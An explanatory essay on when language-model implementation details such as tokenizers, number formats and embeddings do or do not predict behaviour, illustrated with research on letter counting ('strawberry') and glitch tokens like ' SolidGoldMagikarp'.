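# When implementation details of neural networks do and do not predict model behaviour

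## The parts of a language model and what it takes for one to predict behaviour

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants and coding agents use software that picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The engineers who build a model can describe its parts exactly, including where it cuts text into pieces, how many digits it keeps of each number, how much text it can take into account at once and how many stages of computation each piece passes through. They know much less about how the finished model will respond to a given question, because training set the billions of numbers inside it through a very long series of small adjustments that improved its predictions, and nobody chose those numbers directly.

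People use the implementation details of a language model to predict how it will behave. An implementation detail is a fact about a model's tokenizer, number format, architecture, starting weights or hardware, as opposed to what its developers trained it to do. For example, people argue that a model can't spell because it handles text in chunks, or that its sums must be unreliable because it rounds its numbers. Such arguments can sound equally plausible but hold up very differently when someone checks them.

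### One prompt, step by step

One example is the prompt "Define antidisestablishmentarianism" given to the largest of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The developers have published nearly everything about this model.

Before the neural network runs, a fixed program called the tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each with an ID number. A token can be a word, part of a word or a group of digits, and this model's vocabulary holds 250,624 of them. Developers usually build a vocabulary with a program that starts from very small units and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear next to each other in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Common words end up whole, while rare words are split according to these frequencies, not necessarily where a grammarian would split them.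 *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that the long word in the prompt becomes four tokens for a model called Fuyu, five for DeepSeek's R1, six for GPT-5 and nine for the early Llama models. Token boundaries are the implementation detail at issue in most arguments about spelling and arithmetic.

Each token ID picks out one row of a large table, and that row, a list of 6,144 numbers, is the token's embedding. The table has one row per vocabulary entry, so it holds about 1.5 billion numbers, all learned in training. The network never receives letters, and two words that differ by one letter can have IDs that are far apart, so any information about spelling in an embedding has to come from the training text.

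The embeddings then pass through 61 layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, brings information to each position in the text from earlier positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value from the list of numbers at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. The position after the long word can therefore collect information from all the word's fragments and from "Define". The second part, the feed-forward computation, works on each position separately. In most of this model's layers, it consists of 192 alternative blocks, from which a small router selects eight for each token, plus one block that always runs.

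A forward pass is one run through all the layers. Its depth is fixed, so in a model with 61 layers, a comma and the last digit of a hard sum both go through all 61.

Attention is limited to the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The K2-Horizon team first trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens and then extended the window in stages to 512,000; *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with a window of one million. Roberts and colleagues point out that two models with the same nominal window can hold different amounts of the same document. The smallest K2-Horizon model, for example, has only 64,256 vocabulary entries and therefore splits text into more tokens, so its developers trained it on 40,000-token sequences at a stage where the larger models got 32,000. Layers can also differ in how they store earlier text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually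 Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 keep a store that grows with the text, while the other 69 compress the text so far into a state of constant size.

After the last layer, a second table turns the numbers at the final position into one score for each vocabulary entry. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the score and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the user or provider chooses. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) draws these steps for a toy network with eight vocabulary entries and a window of three tokens, which is small enough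 to work through by hand.

The next step is sampling. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, or takes the most probable one, then appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. A chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, is useful because each step becomes input for later passes. A limit on what one pass can compute therefore doesn't necessarily limit the whole reply.

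All of this arithmetic has finite precision. The number format bf16, which developers widely use to run models, stores each number in 16 bits and keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, because the hardware rounds the exact answer, 257, down to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. The order of addition can therefore change the result, and a graphics chip that splits a long sum among many small processors may split it differently from one run to the next. Real systems usually add in a finer format and round afterwards, which makes the discrepancies smaller but doesn't remove them. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code that fixes the order, so that a token's output is identical to the last bit wherever the token sits in a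 batch of requests.

The stored weights also have a precision. The largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes, two bytes for each of its 379 billion weights. Quantization stores a trained model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. Eight-bit versions are now common, and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists them for Qwen, GLM and Nemotron models. DeepSeek-V4 stores a large share of its weights in four bits each, which allows only sixteen distinct bit patterns.

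Before training, developers set a network's weights to random numbers. Two networks with the same design but different starting weights may become equally good at prediction and still end up with quite different weights in corresponding places. The starting weights matter when one model learns from another's output.

### What a calculator's parts predict

*The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982), the opening chapter of a book on vision, distinguishes three levels at which one can explain any device that processes information. Marr's example was a cash register. The top level is the task. The register adds, and addition is the right operation partly because the order of the items shouldn't change the bill. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the register represents numbers. It might use decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds 9. The bottom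 level is the physical realisation, which could be transistors, gears or a child with a pencil.

Transistors can add decimal digits directly, or they can convert them to binary, add, and convert back, so identifying a calculator's chip does not tell you which algorithm it uses. Marr noted that pocket calculators mostly used the first method and general-purpose computers the second. An algorithm can also run on different materials. Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, wooden construction toys, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard method that cannot lose. Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely".

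Algorithms and hardware are only loosely coupled, but the hardware still makes some algorithms efficient and others impractical. In an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) gave the example of splitting a signal into its frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory would use one procedure, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates would use quite another.

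Sometimes a physical limit is enough to predict failure, even if we don't know the algorithm. According to the *Overflow Error* page in the manual for Sharp's EL-8100 calculator, the keys lock when the whole-number part of a result exceeds eight digits. So even without knowing how the calculator carries digits, we can predict that 99,999,999 + 1 will fail and 50,000,000 + 30,000,000 will not.

A limit does not always show in the output. Someone who knows that a calculator stores finitely many digits would predict that 1 ÷ 3 × 3 gives 0.999 and so on. Texas Instruments' *Accuracy Information* confirms that the machine holds 0.9999999999999 internally, but it keeps more digits than it displays, so it rounds the result and shows 1. Other limits matter only in combination with certain procedures. *Calculator Precision* describes a six-digit machine that subtracts 10,000π from 31,416 and gets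 0.1 instead of 0.0734641. Six digits are enough for most calculations, but when the two numbers are nearly equal, the rounding error is large relative to their difference.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models. The task level is the training objective, next-token prediction. The algorithm level covers the representations and procedures the network has learned, and the implementation level covers the artificial neurons and circuits that realise them. Engineering arguments use "implementation details" in a broader sense that spans more than one of these levels. Number formats and chips belong to the implementation level, but the tokenizer belongs to the algorithm level because it is a choice of input representation. Marr pointed out that a representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information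 into the background. Decimal notation, for example, makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse. Similarly, a token ID shows which chunk of text is present but hides its letters. This is a reason to take arguments from the tokenizer seriously, though a trained network may recover the hidden information.

### Four tests

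Almost any wrong answer involves tokens, rounding and a finite number of layers, so it is easy to blame one of them after the fact. Four questions help to separate the good explanations from the rest.

1. Could someone who knew the detail have predicted where the errors fall?
2. Does changing the detail alone change the behaviour?
3. Does the pattern appear in models that share the detail and vanish in those that do not?
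4. Does it survive more training, chain of thought and tools?

A prediction has to be specific enough that it could turn out false. For example, if sums go wrong when the digit groups of the question and the answer don't line up, we can tell which sums the model should get wrong before anyone runs them. "Tokenization causes arithmetic mistakes" is too vague to be a prediction because it is consistent with any result.

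Changing one implementation detail and nothing else gives the best evidence that it causes a behaviour, but this is easier for some details than others. Number format is easy to change. The K2-Horizon team released several of its models in bf16, 8-bit and 4-bit builds, so anyone can ask the same trained model the same question at three precisions. Token boundaries are harder to change because the embedding table is tied to one vocabulary, so a new tokenizer normally requires new training. Researchers can, however, give a trained model the same text split into tokens in an unusual way. Changing the depth or starting weights usually requires training a second model, which is expensive.

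Where nobody can run that experiment, researchers have to compare different models instead, and these comparisons can easily mislead. The two smallest K2-Horizon models have vocabularies of 64,256 and 250,624. If one spelled better than the other, the tokenizer might not be the reason, because the models also differ in depth (28 layers against 36) and in training data (5 trillion tokens against about 22 trillion). *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 256 bytes, which has no multi-letter tokens. An error that byte-level models share with ordinary ones is very unlikely to come from the way ordinary tokenizers group letters. If the error disappears in this model, that is weaker evidence that the grouping causes it, because the model is also tiny and uses a different mix of attention layers.

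Whether a conclusion drawn from an implementation detail holds depends on how broad the conclusion is. A person with an eight-digit calculator and a sheet of paper can add twenty-digit numbers by splitting them up, so the display limit is real but a poor guide to what the person can do. Ku and colleagues make a related distinction, borrowed from cognitive science, between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what shows in a given situation). A failure may reflect the phrasing of the question or the method of evaluation. If a pattern of failure disappears once the model writes out its steps, it may well have come from the implementation detail, but it doesn't justify the claim that language models cannot do the task.

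### What people conclude

How much evidence an inference needs depends on its conclusion. The strictest conclusion is a hard limit. For example, text outside the context window cannot affect the next token, however the model was trained, unless a tool brings that text back in. One advantage of such a claim is that a single counterexample would refute it. But hard limits tend to be narrower than people make them sound. Fixed depth limits the number of layers in one forward pass, but not the total across a reply of several thousand tokens, which takes many passes.

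Predicting a pattern of errors is a weaker claim because it means only that mistakes will cluster on certain inputs. A single answer can't confirm or refute it, so testing it requires many trials and a comparison with inputs that the implementation detail shouldn't affect.

Rounding can cause random variation, so two runs of the same prompt may diverge at some token. Rounding alone gives no reason to expect that the second run will be worse or that the answers will lean towards a particular opinion. A consistent lean therefore needs an explanation beyond random noise.

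The boldest inferences go from a fact about a model's parts to a conclusion about its thinking or values, such as that a system which computes next-token probabilities cannot reason, or that a compressed copy of a model must keep the original's principles. These inferences need a further premise about what reasoning is or what it takes to have a value, and a description of the parts doesn't supply one. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that the familiar description of language models as pattern-matchers fits their training objective but barely describes the algorithm they learn. For questions about consciousness, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) splits Marr's physical level into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its surroundings. Someone who argues that a machine can't be conscious because of what it is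 made of could mean any of these three, and evidence about one may have no bearing on the others.

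## Counting the letters in a word

In 2024 people noticed that language models that could write working programs often gave the wrong answer to "How many r's are in strawberry?" The answer is three, but the models tended to answer two. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) credits the question to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The question has since become the standard example of a mistake that people explain by an implementation detail.

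The usual explanation is that a model can't count the letters in a word because it never receives them. A tokenizer typically splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", as *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) notes, so the network receives only three ID numbers. A forum discussion, *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, similarly argues that the model can't attend to individual characters, so a task that would be trivial with characters as input becomes hard. Researchers often agree, at least in part. In *StochasTok*, for example, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) call tokenization a key factor in these failures.

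Two of the three tokens in "strawberry" contain an r, so a model that counted tokens containing an r would wrongly answer two. This explanation fits the error, but anyone could make it up after seeing the answer.

### What the explanation predicts

If models miscount letters because tokens hide them, errors among words of the same length should depend on how the tokenizer splits each word. The direction of the effect is less obvious. Splitting a word into more tokens could make it easier, because shorter tokens hide fewer letters, and single-letter tokens hide none. But it could also make the word harder, because the model has more tokens to spell and more counts to add.

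It also follows that models that read text one character at a time should not make these mistakes, and that an ordinary model should stop making them once it has written out the letters, because the letters are then in its input.

### Counting is not locating

Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested the first prediction on a large scale in *CharBench*. They sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a text collection and turned them into four kinds of question: how often a given letter occurs, how many different letters there are, and where a given letter first and last occurs. Positions start from 0, so the last n in "cinnamon" is at position 7. They put the questions to seven models, none newer than the GPT-4o generation, and told them to reply with only a number. This stopped the models from spelling the word out first, so the scores show what they could do without written steps, which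 is less than a chat assistant can do with them.

Accuracy averaged 50.3% and ranged from 34.7% for Mistral-7B to 70.7% for GPT-4o. The "strawberry" questions were the easiest of the four types, and GPT-4o got 89.5% of them right.

Uzan and Pinter then scored each answer as 1 or 0 and calculated the correlation between correctness and various properties of the word. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls perfectly linearly as the property increases, and 0 means no linear relation. The table gives averages over the seven models.

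| Task | Accuracy | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | n/a |
| Count different letters | 48.0% | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | n/a |
| Find first occurrence | 43.6% | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find last occurrence | 32.4% | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens in a word hardly matters for counting one letter. Based on squared correlations, the number of tokens is associated with about 0.25% of the variation, word length with about 4% and the true count with about 9%. So "strawberry" is probably hard mainly because it has three r's. The models also tended to count too low, which fits the famous answer of two.

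A bias towards small answers could explain some of this. Most letters in a short word occur once, so a model that usually answers "one" would do well overall and fail on repeated letters. Mistral-7B seems to fit this pattern somewhat. It got 72% on counting one letter, ten points more than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, but only 16% to 31% on the other three tasks. Its counting accuracy also fell more steeply than any other model's as the true count increased.

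These figures don't rule out a small effect of the split. The arguments above support effects in both directions, which could partly cancel. Counting accuracy also correlates at −0.14 with the average number of letters per token, as the sealed-box version would predict. But long words tend to have more letters per token and are harder anyway, so this correlation is difficult to interpret.

By contrast, when GPT-4o had to locate a letter, its accuracy was most strongly related to the length of the token containing that letter (−0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last). Word length was less strongly related to accuracy (−0.14 and −0.18), so it is unlikely to fully explain this relation. Some weaker models seem to have relied on guessing instead. Three of them were much better at finding the last occurrence when it was near the end of the word, which would be expected if they tended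 to answer with a high number.

It makes sense that the tokenizer would matter more here. To find the last r in "st", "raw", "berry", a model needs to know that the first two tokens have two and three letters and that the last r is fourth in "berry", then add these numbers to get 9. To count the r's, it only needs to know that "raw" has one and "berry" has two, or to have learned the total for the whole word. A long token also has more places where the letter could be, and the model has to have learned the right one.

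In Uzan and Pinter's analysis, different models got different questions wrong when counting one letter, but their errors at finding the last occurrence overlapped a great deal. This contrast is probably uninformative, because it could appear even if the models had nothing in common. Most models failed most of the questions about last occurrences. If two models each fail 79% of the questions at random, both will fail about 65% of the questions that at least one of them fails. With failure rates around 20%, as in counting, that figure is about 11%.

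### Separating tokens from length

Long words usually have more tokens, so a fair test has to separate length from token count. Tuck and Verma (2025) did this in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* using the New York Times Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle that asks for as many words as possible made from seven given letters, each word including one required letter. They ran 58 puzzles, with 2,007 different target words, on five Qwen3 models that share one tokenizer, and on GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

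The number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to the Qwen3 models' success after accounting for word length. Averaged over every model and setting, the models found 25% of the target words that are a single token for Qwen3 and only 7% of those with three tokens. But words with three tokens are also longer, so Tuck and Verma calculated partial correlations, which measure how one property relates to success after accounting for the other. For the Qwen3 models, the partial correlation was −0.40 for word length and −0.004 for the number of tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero.

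Among words of equal length, the number of tokens had a small effect in the middle of the range. The models found 27% of five-letter words with one token and 22% of those with two, but there was no clear effect for words of four or seven letters. This is good evidence against the idea that more tokens always mean more errors. It is weaker evidence about how well a model can identify the letters in a token it is given, because a Spelling Bee player has to come up with words, whereas the "strawberry" question supplies the word.

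At least 83% of people found each of the words "data", "papa", "nana", "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed each one more than 93% of the time. Nearly all the words on Tuck and Verma's list of such failures have a repeated letter. They guess that the models prefer typical-looking letter sequences, but they didn't test this. Repeated letters also cause trouble in counting, though the two problems may have different causes.

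### How a model learns spelling it never sees

A more basic problem with the sealed-box picture is that models can spell. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, showed four models of about seven billion parameters three examples of words written with spaces between the letters, then asked them to write a new token the same way. They tested only words and fragments of at least five letters that are single tokens, such as "libert", so that token boundaries couldn't reveal the spelling. Llama3-8B spelled 94% of them perfectly, and Amber, the weakest model, spelled 59%.

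The model must have got this information from its training text. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) changed the training data and the tokenizer to see which mattered, and found two ways a model can pick it up. One is through the tokenizer's merge rules, which leave statistical traces of the letters in the sequence of tokens. The other is through the link between a word's form and its meaning. For example, English words that end in "-ly" are mostly adverbs, so a model that learns which words behave like adverbs has also learned something about how they end.

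These hints are weak, and a model needs a lot of text to add them up. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained models on 19 artificial tasks that isolate skills with letters, and found that the skills appeared suddenly and only late in training. They describe the difficulty as low mutual information, meaning that a token's ID carries very little information about its letters. The sudden jump fits a model from physics called percolation. If you keep adding random links between points, the points form many small clusters until the links pass a certain density, and then most of the points quickly join into one large cluster. In the same way, scattered facts about which tokens contain which letters may be of little use until there are enough of them to connect. Cosma and colleagues argue that learning spelling is not fundamentally different from learning common-sense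 facts.

The tokenizer stays the same throughout training, while the ability to spell goes from almost absent to present. So we can infer from the hidden letters that spelling will be slow to learn and that small or briefly trained models will be bad at it, but not that a large model can't do it.

Hiraoka and Inui also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain, to find where the spelling is stored. From the embedding alone, a probe could identify a token's first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the four models, but it did progressively worse on later letters. Probes identified those letters better from higher layers. In Llama3-8B, for example, accuracy rose sharply a little before the middle layer. Part of the rise towards the last layer is expected, because the probe read the activations from which the model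 was about to produce that letter, so the letter had to be present by the last layer. But the weak results from the embeddings suggest that the model works out most of a word's spelling when it needs it, rather than just looking it up in the embedding table.

This helps explain why models often can't name the letter at a given position in a token they can spell from start to finish, a gap that Hiraoka and Inui point out. When a model spells, each letter it writes becomes input for the next step, so after "l a n g" it only has to produce the next letter. To name the fifth letter directly, it has to do all of that in one step and also keep track of the position.

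How much information a model holds about the letters also depends on how familiar the text is. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained probes to predict, from the internal representations of Qwen-2.5-7B, how many times each character occurs in a text. The probes did best on ordinary words and special symbols, worse on words with typos and worst on random letters, as one would expect if the model has learned the spelling of particular words. Unfamiliar ways of splitting text complicate this further, as the next section explains.

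### Wrong counts with the letters in view

An ordinary text model that has spelled out a word can attend to each letter separately. If hidden letters were the only problem, the model should then count correctly.

Tokenization doesn't always explain a miscount. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* gives an example in which a model told to think step by step wrote "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y", remarked that it could see one R, and then concluded that there were two. Once the model had spelled out the word, the original three tokens were no longer an obstacle. It may have seen the wrong answer in training, or counting a short list may itself have been the hard part, but a single transcript isn't enough to tell which.

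A more recent case got far more attention. In September 2026, a content creator called Husk posted a video of ChatGPT's Voice mode counting the e's in "seventeen". Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes how it answered three instead of four, spelled the word correctly as "S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n", and answered three again. Husk pointed out the mistake repeatedly, and the last reply was "No, it's still three."

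The clip isn't evidence of how well GPT-6 counts. In the video, ChatGPT also named GPT-6 as its underlying model, and many viewers probably took the clip as evidence about OpenAI's best model at the time. But an OpenAI employee replied that Voice was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions on to a stronger model but didn't in this conversation.

The usual explanation about tokens doesn't fit this conversation very well either. The conversation was spoken, and a speech model may divide its input into slices of sound that have little to do with the fragments a text tokenizer produces. More importantly, the model spelled the word correctly. Its own reply contained all four e's and the count was still wrong, so the error lay in the counting or in sticking to an earlier answer. This is only one conversation, chosen because it was funny, so it doesn't show how often this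 happens. But it is enough to refute the claim that a model with access to the letters will count them correctly.

### Giving the same model letters to read

Until recently it was impractical to change only the way an existing model reads text. In 2026, researchers from LMU Munich, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions published a practical way to do something close to this in *Nature*. They convert existing models to read bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter is one byte. According to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the conversion takes less than 1% of the training that such a model would typically need.

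*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains how it works for a model called Olmo 3. The method keeps the large stack of layers in the middle and replaces the parts at either end. A small network reads the bytes, and another component groups them into patches, which at first follow the boundaries of the old tokens. The original layers process the patches, and a second small network turns the result back into bytes, one at a time. During training, the original layers are first frozen while the new parts learn to imitate the old tokenizer and embeddings. The whole model then trains together and can start to use the letters.

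The score on tests of spelling and manipulating letters rose from 56.0 to 75.1. 何 (2026), in *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*, reports that it rose from 54.3 to 78.1 in the *Nature* version. The team also converted Qwen3 and Llama 3. The converted models did about as well as the originals on general tests of science, mathematics, programming and reading, but were slightly worse at writing code that runs on the first attempt.

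The earlier version reports that scores on multiple-choice science questions barely changed, from 66.3 to 65.5. Mathematics scores fell further, from 55.3 to 48.9, but Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the extra training in general, since continuing to train the original model had a similar effect. Whatever its effect on spelling, the tokenizer seems to have little influence on what the model knows about science.

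But the team also added exercises in manipulating letters to the training data, about 75 million tokens in a mix of 172 billion, and this practice alone could have raised the score. They therefore trained the original Olmo 3 on the same mix for the same number of tokens, and the converted model still did better. So reading bytes helps, but the full gain of about 20 points came from bytes and practice together.

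Three byte-level models of roughly similar size, which other teams had trained from scratch, scored between 47 and 49 on the same letter tests. They receive every letter and still fail about half the time, scoring lower than the ordinary Olmo 3, whose input isn't split into letters. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 made up for its disadvantage with more training, and that skill with letters depends mainly on scale but comes sooner in models that read bytes. This fits well with Cosma and colleagues' finding that the skill emerges late.

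### Practical tasks and reasoning models

Few people need a chatbot to count letters, but software agents do read maps drawn in characters, line up tables and mask digits in phone numbers, and these tasks depend on the exact position of each character. Hou and colleagues collected ten tasks of this kind, with 1,700 test items, and kept the logic simple so that errors would mostly come from misreading the characters. The table shows some of the results. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and DeepSeek-V3 is not. The table has two columns for o4-mini because users can set how much it reasons.

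| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the final text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Mask digits in phone, card and ID numbers | 54% | 96% | 86% | 88% | 98% |
| Judge a board with diagonal lines of five stones | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% | 94% |
| Restore text with swapped characters | 70% | 77% | 20% | 47% | 91% |
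| Encode and decode simple ciphers | 30% | 43% | 14% | 38% | 40% |
| Draw tables with aligned columns | 41% | 24% | 34% | 59% | 36% |

The two columns for o4-mini are the cleanest comparison because they share the same model and tokenizer. More reasoning alone raised its score on the diagonal lines from 42% to 97%. The reason can be seen in the reasoning traces, where DeepSeek-R1 first wrote out each row of the board character by character, which undoes the tokenizer's merging of neighbouring stones. A later section explains why writing out steps helps models in general.

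Reasoning uses many more tokens, however. On the keystroke task, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 21 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,102. Small models also don't always benefit. A seven-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's reasoning did worse on most tasks than a comparable model without that training. When Hou and colleagues forced it to reason for longer on a task with DNA and protein sequences, its score peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then dropped.

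Hou and colleagues attribute many of the failures to tokenization, but they never changed the tokenizer, so their explanation is uncertain. The keystroke task, for example, includes backspaces, which a model has to apply in the right order even if it can identify every character. The best models' remaining failures also don't look much like an inability to identify letters. On the ciphers, GPT-5 got only 40% of the answers exactly right, but its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones. It was presumably handling nearly all the characters correctly and making an occasional mistake in a long string.

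The Spelling Bee results support the same conclusion. Tuck and Verma scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words it finds. A perfect list scores 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.36 without reasoning and 0.68 with it. GPT-5-mini reached 0.76, and the best Qwen3 model reached 0.34. All of these models read tokens, so hidden letters do not easily explain such large differences between model families.

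"Strawberry" is no longer a good test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the plain question correctly, but that small changes, such as adding an r to the word or substituting a made-up word, could still cause errors. The examples are a handful of screenshots from deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they give no error rate. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question directly. The scores in the table probably understate what the best models can do now, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. To test a current model, it would be more informative to ask about a long made-up word with several repeated letters, once with room to reason and once without.

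## Glitch tokens and unusual ways of splitting text

A model that can't count the r's in "strawberry" can still explain what a strawberry is. But models have learned almost nothing about a small number of tokens, and these tokens cause much stranger errors.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident. They were sorting the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same tokenizer, into clusters of related words, and they looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept appearing even though they were unrelated to the clusters, such as " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token). A web search found nothing useful, so they asked ChatGPT to repeat the strings. It answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan".

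They then asked an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave the few thousand failures to ChatGPT for a second try. That left 374 tokens, about 133 of which they called "truly weird". For example, when they asked GPT-3 to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk." The rest were milder, often word fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT turned into "physics".

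*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), a follow-up post, reports that after three examples of repetition, GPT-J repeated all 100 nonsense strings but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. Odd spelling therefore wasn't the cause of the failures. The model usually receives a nonsense string as several ordinary tokens, but it receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token.

### How a token ends up untrained

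Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* soon traced several of the names to the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one comment at a time. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. If the text used to build the tokenizer included these threads, the usernames would have been frequent enough to become single tokens. If the developers then left the threads out of the text used to train the network, the tokens would have kept their IDs but hardly ever appeared in training. OpenAI hasn't published either collection of text, so this is an informed guess, but it fits the facts well.

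Merging also creates little-used tokens, because the shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary even if they rarely appear alone afterwards. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", which Qwen3.8's tokenizer uses as a step towards "Infrastructure".

In a model with separate tables for input and output, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. The embedding of a token that never appears keeps its random starting values, or can shrink towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step. When a user types the token, the first layer receives numbers that it never learned to handle.

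GPT-2 is more complicated because it uses one table both to look up input tokens and to score possible next tokens. Each training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers every other token's score, roughly in proportion to the probability the model had given it. A token that never appears in training is never the correct one, so training only lowers its score. All unused tokens get nearly the same updates, so their entries in the table end up close together, though not where they started.

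Where the embeddings of glitch tokens lie depends on the model. In GPT-J, the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is about 0.06 from the average of all embeddings, while a typical token's is 1.00 away. In GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens among those farthest from the average.

### Finding them before trying a prompt

Untrained embeddings look different from trained ones, so anyone with the weights can list candidate glitch tokens without running the model. Land and Bartolo (2024) turned this into a general method in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They rank the vocabulary by how closely each token's embedding resembles that of an untrained token, then ask the model to repeat the top-ranked tokens. They also checked the ranking for OLMo, a model with public training text, against how often each token occurs in that text.

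" SolidGoldMagikarp" is a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three share a tokenizer, so the vocabulary alone isn't enough to predict the failures. They depend on which tokens appeared in a particular model's training data, which leaves traces in the weights. The method uses these traces to list inputs that should fail, an unusually specific prediction to get from an implementation detail, and checking each input takes seconds.

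The method also helps with some models whose weights are secret. GPT-5 shares its tokenizer with GPT-oss, whose weights OpenAI has released. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found about 936 tokens with very small embeddings in a vocabulary of about 200,000. Finke also looked at non-English tokens with unusually large embeddings, many of which were phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Finke asked several models to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. GPT-5 was wrong all four times on roughly two-fifths of them. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly.

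The comparison with Claude suggests that the strings aren't too obscure to translate. But these tokens had large embeddings, which doesn't fit the simple rule that untrained embeddings are small. GPT-5 could translate some of them, so its training text probably contained them at least a few times. One reader objected that embedding size depends on too many things to be conclusive, which seems right. Embedding size is a good way to find candidate glitch tokens, but someone still has to test them.

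### Glitch tokens in newer models

Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including some from 2026. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. The table shows six of the models in pairs that share a vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Glitch tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.2% |
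| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 18.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 31,040 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.9% |

These shares are far higher than the 0.7% that Rumbelow and Watkins found, but the definition is much broader and includes ordinary words whose letters the model miscounts. The larger Llama model failed on 28% fewer tokens than the smaller one with the same vocabulary, so many of these failures probably reflect how well a model spells. The table therefore doesn't show that glitch tokens in the original sense have become more common.

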